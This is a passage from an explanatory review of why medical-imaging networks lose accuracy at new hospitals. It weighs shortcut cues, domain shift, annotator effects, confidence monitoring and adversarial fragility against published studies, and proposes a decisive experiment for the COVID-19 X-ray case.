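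The experiment does not explain why the single-hospital networks lost accuracy on each other's images. Each network trained on images from one hospital system, so the hospital could not serve as a cue, but there may have been cues within the hospital. Mount Sinai's emergency department and inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers, a network could tell their images apart without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The patients also differed between the hospitals, since most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines on the wards. The labels differed too, because the software at Mount Sinai counted a case as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Domain shift, a label-relation shift and a cue all fit the results. To tell them apart, the same radiologists would have to relabel a sample from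 each hospital, and evaluators would have to compare the networks on similar patients.

Some misleading cues cause no drop in performance at other hospitals. Zech and colleagues mention the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube may do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### COVID-19 images from mixed sources

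Early COVID-19 detectors had an extreme version of the same problem. Their developers often took images of infected patients from one collection and images of other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this practice with two datasets:

- Dataset I combines 408 images from a web collection, many of them cropped from the figures of scientific papers, with 112,120 NIH images from before the pandemic.
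- Dataset II combines 1,596 images of COVID-19 patients from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain with 96,270 images of other patients from one hospital there.

*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes networks that were trained on one of two datasets and tested on both. On the other dataset, the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for networks trained on Dataset I and from 0.995 to 0.70 for those trained on Dataset II. Nine other network designs also did much worse on outside data.

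To find out what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues began with *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted left-right markers and shoulders, and also the image borders. Such maps can suggest what a network relies on, but they are poor proof of it. In tests by Chapagai and colleagues, the brightest point on the map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for at most 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for a point that radiologists chose. Adding information from the maps to the network's own confidence also barely improved the detection of errors.

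DeGrave and colleagues therefore edited the images. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers of a COVID-19 patient and an uninfected patient. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the infected one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds by more than the marker did, and none lowered them by more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to appear in COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

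These edits show that the networks used medically irrelevant cues, but not how much of the drop those cues explain. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease. They reason that about half of the networks' advantage over guessing disappeared on outside data, and that some of the rest may come from cues present in both datasets, such as shoulder position. However, ordinary domain shift could have caused some of that loss, if real signs of disease look different in images from other machines.

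They did test one alternative explanation, that the two datasets might have defined the disease differently, since a positive laboratory test does not guarantee that anything shows on an X-ray. The gap remained when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so this kind of label-relation shift is an unlikely explanation.

The direction from which the X-rays entered the body illustrates how strong a cue can be. They entered from the front in 58.1% of the Spanish COVID-19 images and 4.7% of the other Spanish images. By the formula for a model that uses only the hospital, a model that used only this direction would have an AUC of 0.77 on Dataset II. In Dataset I the difference is reversed. The X-rays entered from the front in 26% of the images in the web collection and 40% of those from NIH, so the same model would have an AUC of about 0.43, worse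 than guessing. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise the direction at new hospitals, but they did not show how heavily these detectors relied on it.

Performance can drop even when the new data come from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of patients from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set that also supplied its training data and 0.67 on another set, whose collection continued for almost a year longer. The patients, the virus and the treatment may all have changed, which could explain the drop without a change of scanner.

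The COVID-19 datasets lack infected and uninfected patients from the same source, so methods such as DANN, which train a network to ignore the source, cannot help either. Ignoring the source would mean ignoring the disease. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* comes closer to a same-source control. It keeps the source fixed by using patients from one British hospital trust, and changes which of them count as cases, for example by adding patients with other kinds of pneumonia. This tests whether a network detects COVID-19 in particular or pneumonia in general.

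### Scanners and annotators

When the task is to outline a lesion, the person who drew the reference outline matters as well as the scanner. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, tried to separate the two for brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. Their causal graph has two steps. The scanner $S$ and the disease produce the image $X$, and then the image and the annotator $A$ produce the outline $Y$:

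$$P(X,Y\mid S,A)=P(X\mid S)\,P(Y\mid X,A).$$

A new hospital may change either factor or both. To estimate the score if only one had changed, the method gives each source example the weight

$$w=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(X\mid S)}{P_{\text{old}}(X\mid S)}\quad\text{or}\quad w=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(Y\mid X,A)}{P_{\text{old}}(Y\mid X,A)}.$$

Domain classifiers estimate the ratios, and Shapley attribution divides the total drop between the two steps. The method assumes that the graph is correct, that each step can change without affecting the other, and that there are enough examples to train the classifiers.

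The data covered 53 patients, four centres and seven annotators. In one experiment, the researchers trained on one annotator's outlines and tested on another's. In the other, they trained on data from three centres and tested on data from the fourth. They measured agreement with the *Dice score*, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. The table shows the average share of the drop for each step, with the spread after the ± sign.

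| What the researchers changed | Due to scanner, Dice | Due to annotator, Dice | Due to scanner, F1 | Due to annotator, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 1.6% ± 7.1 | 7.4% ± 8.9 | 5.8% ± 12.3 | 12.8% ± 14.8 |
| Centre | 6.5% ± 9.1 | 2.6% ± 5.8 | 14.2% ± 12.9 | 8.4% ± 9.8 |

On average the method assigned the larger share of the F1 loss to whatever the researchers had changed, which is encouraging. But when they changed only the annotator, the scanner's share was nearly half as large as the annotator's, although it should have been about zero. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that annotators may have marked different subsets of patients or changed their habits over time. Errors in the weights could also produce this result, and 53 patients are few for this kind of estimate. The researchers have not yet tried the method on artificial data with a known answer.

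The experiments support the view that annotators can matter as much as scanners. They are weaker evidence about the scanners themselves, because each centre also had its own patients, and the graph counts any difference between patients as part of the scanner's effect. The graph also omits spurious cues and attackers. The experiments lacked a control in which the same patients were scanned at both centres and the same two annotators outlined every scan.

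### Two pathology sites with large shifts and one large drop

A large input shift may do no harm. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) studied PathGen-CLIP, a model that matches microscope images of tissue to descriptions such as "tumor" or "normal". The study used Camelyon17, a collection of images from five hospitals. Three hospitals had the same type of scanner and served as the reference, while the other two each had a different type. Half of the images from every hospital showed tumours, so the disease rate could not explain a difference between hospitals. The model had not trained on any of these images.

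| | Site with Hamamatsu scanner | Site with Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift, two standard distances | about 25 times normal variation | about 25 times normal variation |
| Input shift, Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |
| Change in confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

By one measure, the input shift was twice as large at the site where the model did slightly better as at the site where it did much worse. An evaluator who had measured only the inputs would have warned of a problem at both sites.

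Guan and Zhou propose watching the model's confidence instead. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability of a tumour in image $i$, their measure is

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i-0.5\right|.$$

Predictions of 0.1 and 0.9 give a confidence of 0.8, and predictions of 0.45 and 0.55 give 0.1. Confidence fell where the AUC fell and rose where it rose, in all 20 batches from each site. But the batches from a site are samples of the same images, so the 40 batches amount to only two comparisons. Checking confidence would also miss some failures, because a network that relies on a left-right marker or is under attack can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

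The most natural explanation for the drop at the Hamamatsu site is domain shift. The two sites differed from the reference in staining and patients as well as scanners, so the data do not show which difference caused the drop. The model could also have relied on a cue from its original training, for instance if tumours in those images tended to have a certain stain colour. Scanning the same slides on both machines would isolate the effect of the scanner, and restaining tissue from the same patients would isolate the effect of the stain.

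### Attacks and fragile features

Medical networks are as easy to attack as others. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues on five medical tasks. They trained networks on attacked images with labels that look wrong, then tested them on ordinary images. The networks did far better than chance, scoring 59% on a tissue task where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Medical images therefore also contain useful non-robust features.

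Mouton and colleagues then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which should depend less on such features. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies. The corrupted images had faults such as blur, noise and changed contrast.

| Task and training | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | about 0% |
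| Tissue, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% | about 0% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% | 59.0% |

Adversarial training improved performance on corrupted images in four of the five tasks, all but pneumonia. This fits the idea that fragile features cause both kinds of failure, but adversarial training also changes a network in other ways. The study lacked a control network trained normally on blurred and noisy copies, which might do as well on corrupted images and still be easy to attack. It also used artificial faults in images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Whether fragile features explain any of the drop in performance between real hospitals remains untested.

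There is much less evidence about real attackers. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in eye medicine, summarises why American healthcare might attract them: payment can depend on meeting diagnostic criteria, images are highly standardised, and many systems use similar networks. But its example of an attack is hypothetical. In 2019 *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* called the danger of attacks "somewhat theoretical at present", although researchers had already made a model misclassify harmless moles as cancer by adding noise to the picture or just rotating it.

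Later work has mostly added laboratory demonstrations. *The Threat of Adversarial Attack* attacks a system that detects COVID-19 in CT scans and names insurance fraud as a risk, but reports no case of it. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* tests both a model and human readers on adversarial images. Recamara (2026), in *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect*, describes insurers strengthening their defences against synthetic material, but this fraud is meant to deceive insurers and does not show that anyone has altered a scan to fool a diagnostic model. Such a case could easily go unnoticed, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

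An attack is still a poor explanation for the X-ray results, because the images came from hospital archives and research collections, and no one obviously stood to gain from the errors.

### The smallest experiment that would decide the X-ray case

Evaluators could tell whether a cue or a domain shift caused the COVID-19 networks' failures without training anything new. They would collect X-rays of about 200 infected and 200 uninfected patients from the Valencian hospitals that supplied the COVID-19 images in Dataset II. All the patients should be new to the network, and both groups' X-rays should come from the same machines and weeks, with the same mix of X-ray directions. The uninfected patients should also have about the same mix of other lung problems as the uninfected patients in Dataset II, because a different mix may make them harder to tell apart from the infected patients.

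These images come from the original hospitals, but their source no longer predicts the disease. This is the "old site, broken cue" cell of the crossed design. If the AUC falls from 0.995 to around 0.70, the original score came mostly from the cue, even if X-rays contain too little information for anyone to do better than 0.70. With 200 patients in each group, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.05, small enough to distinguish 0.70 from 0.995.

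If the AUC stays high or falls only part of the way, evaluators would need a second set of 400, collected the same way at a hospital outside the region. Dataset I can't replace this second set, because its sources also almost determine the labels. The values below are invented.

| Old hospitals, cue broken | New hospital, cue broken | Explanation for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | The network relied on the source of the image |
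| 0.99 | 0.70 | The network reads the disease, but not on the new hospital's images |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | Both |
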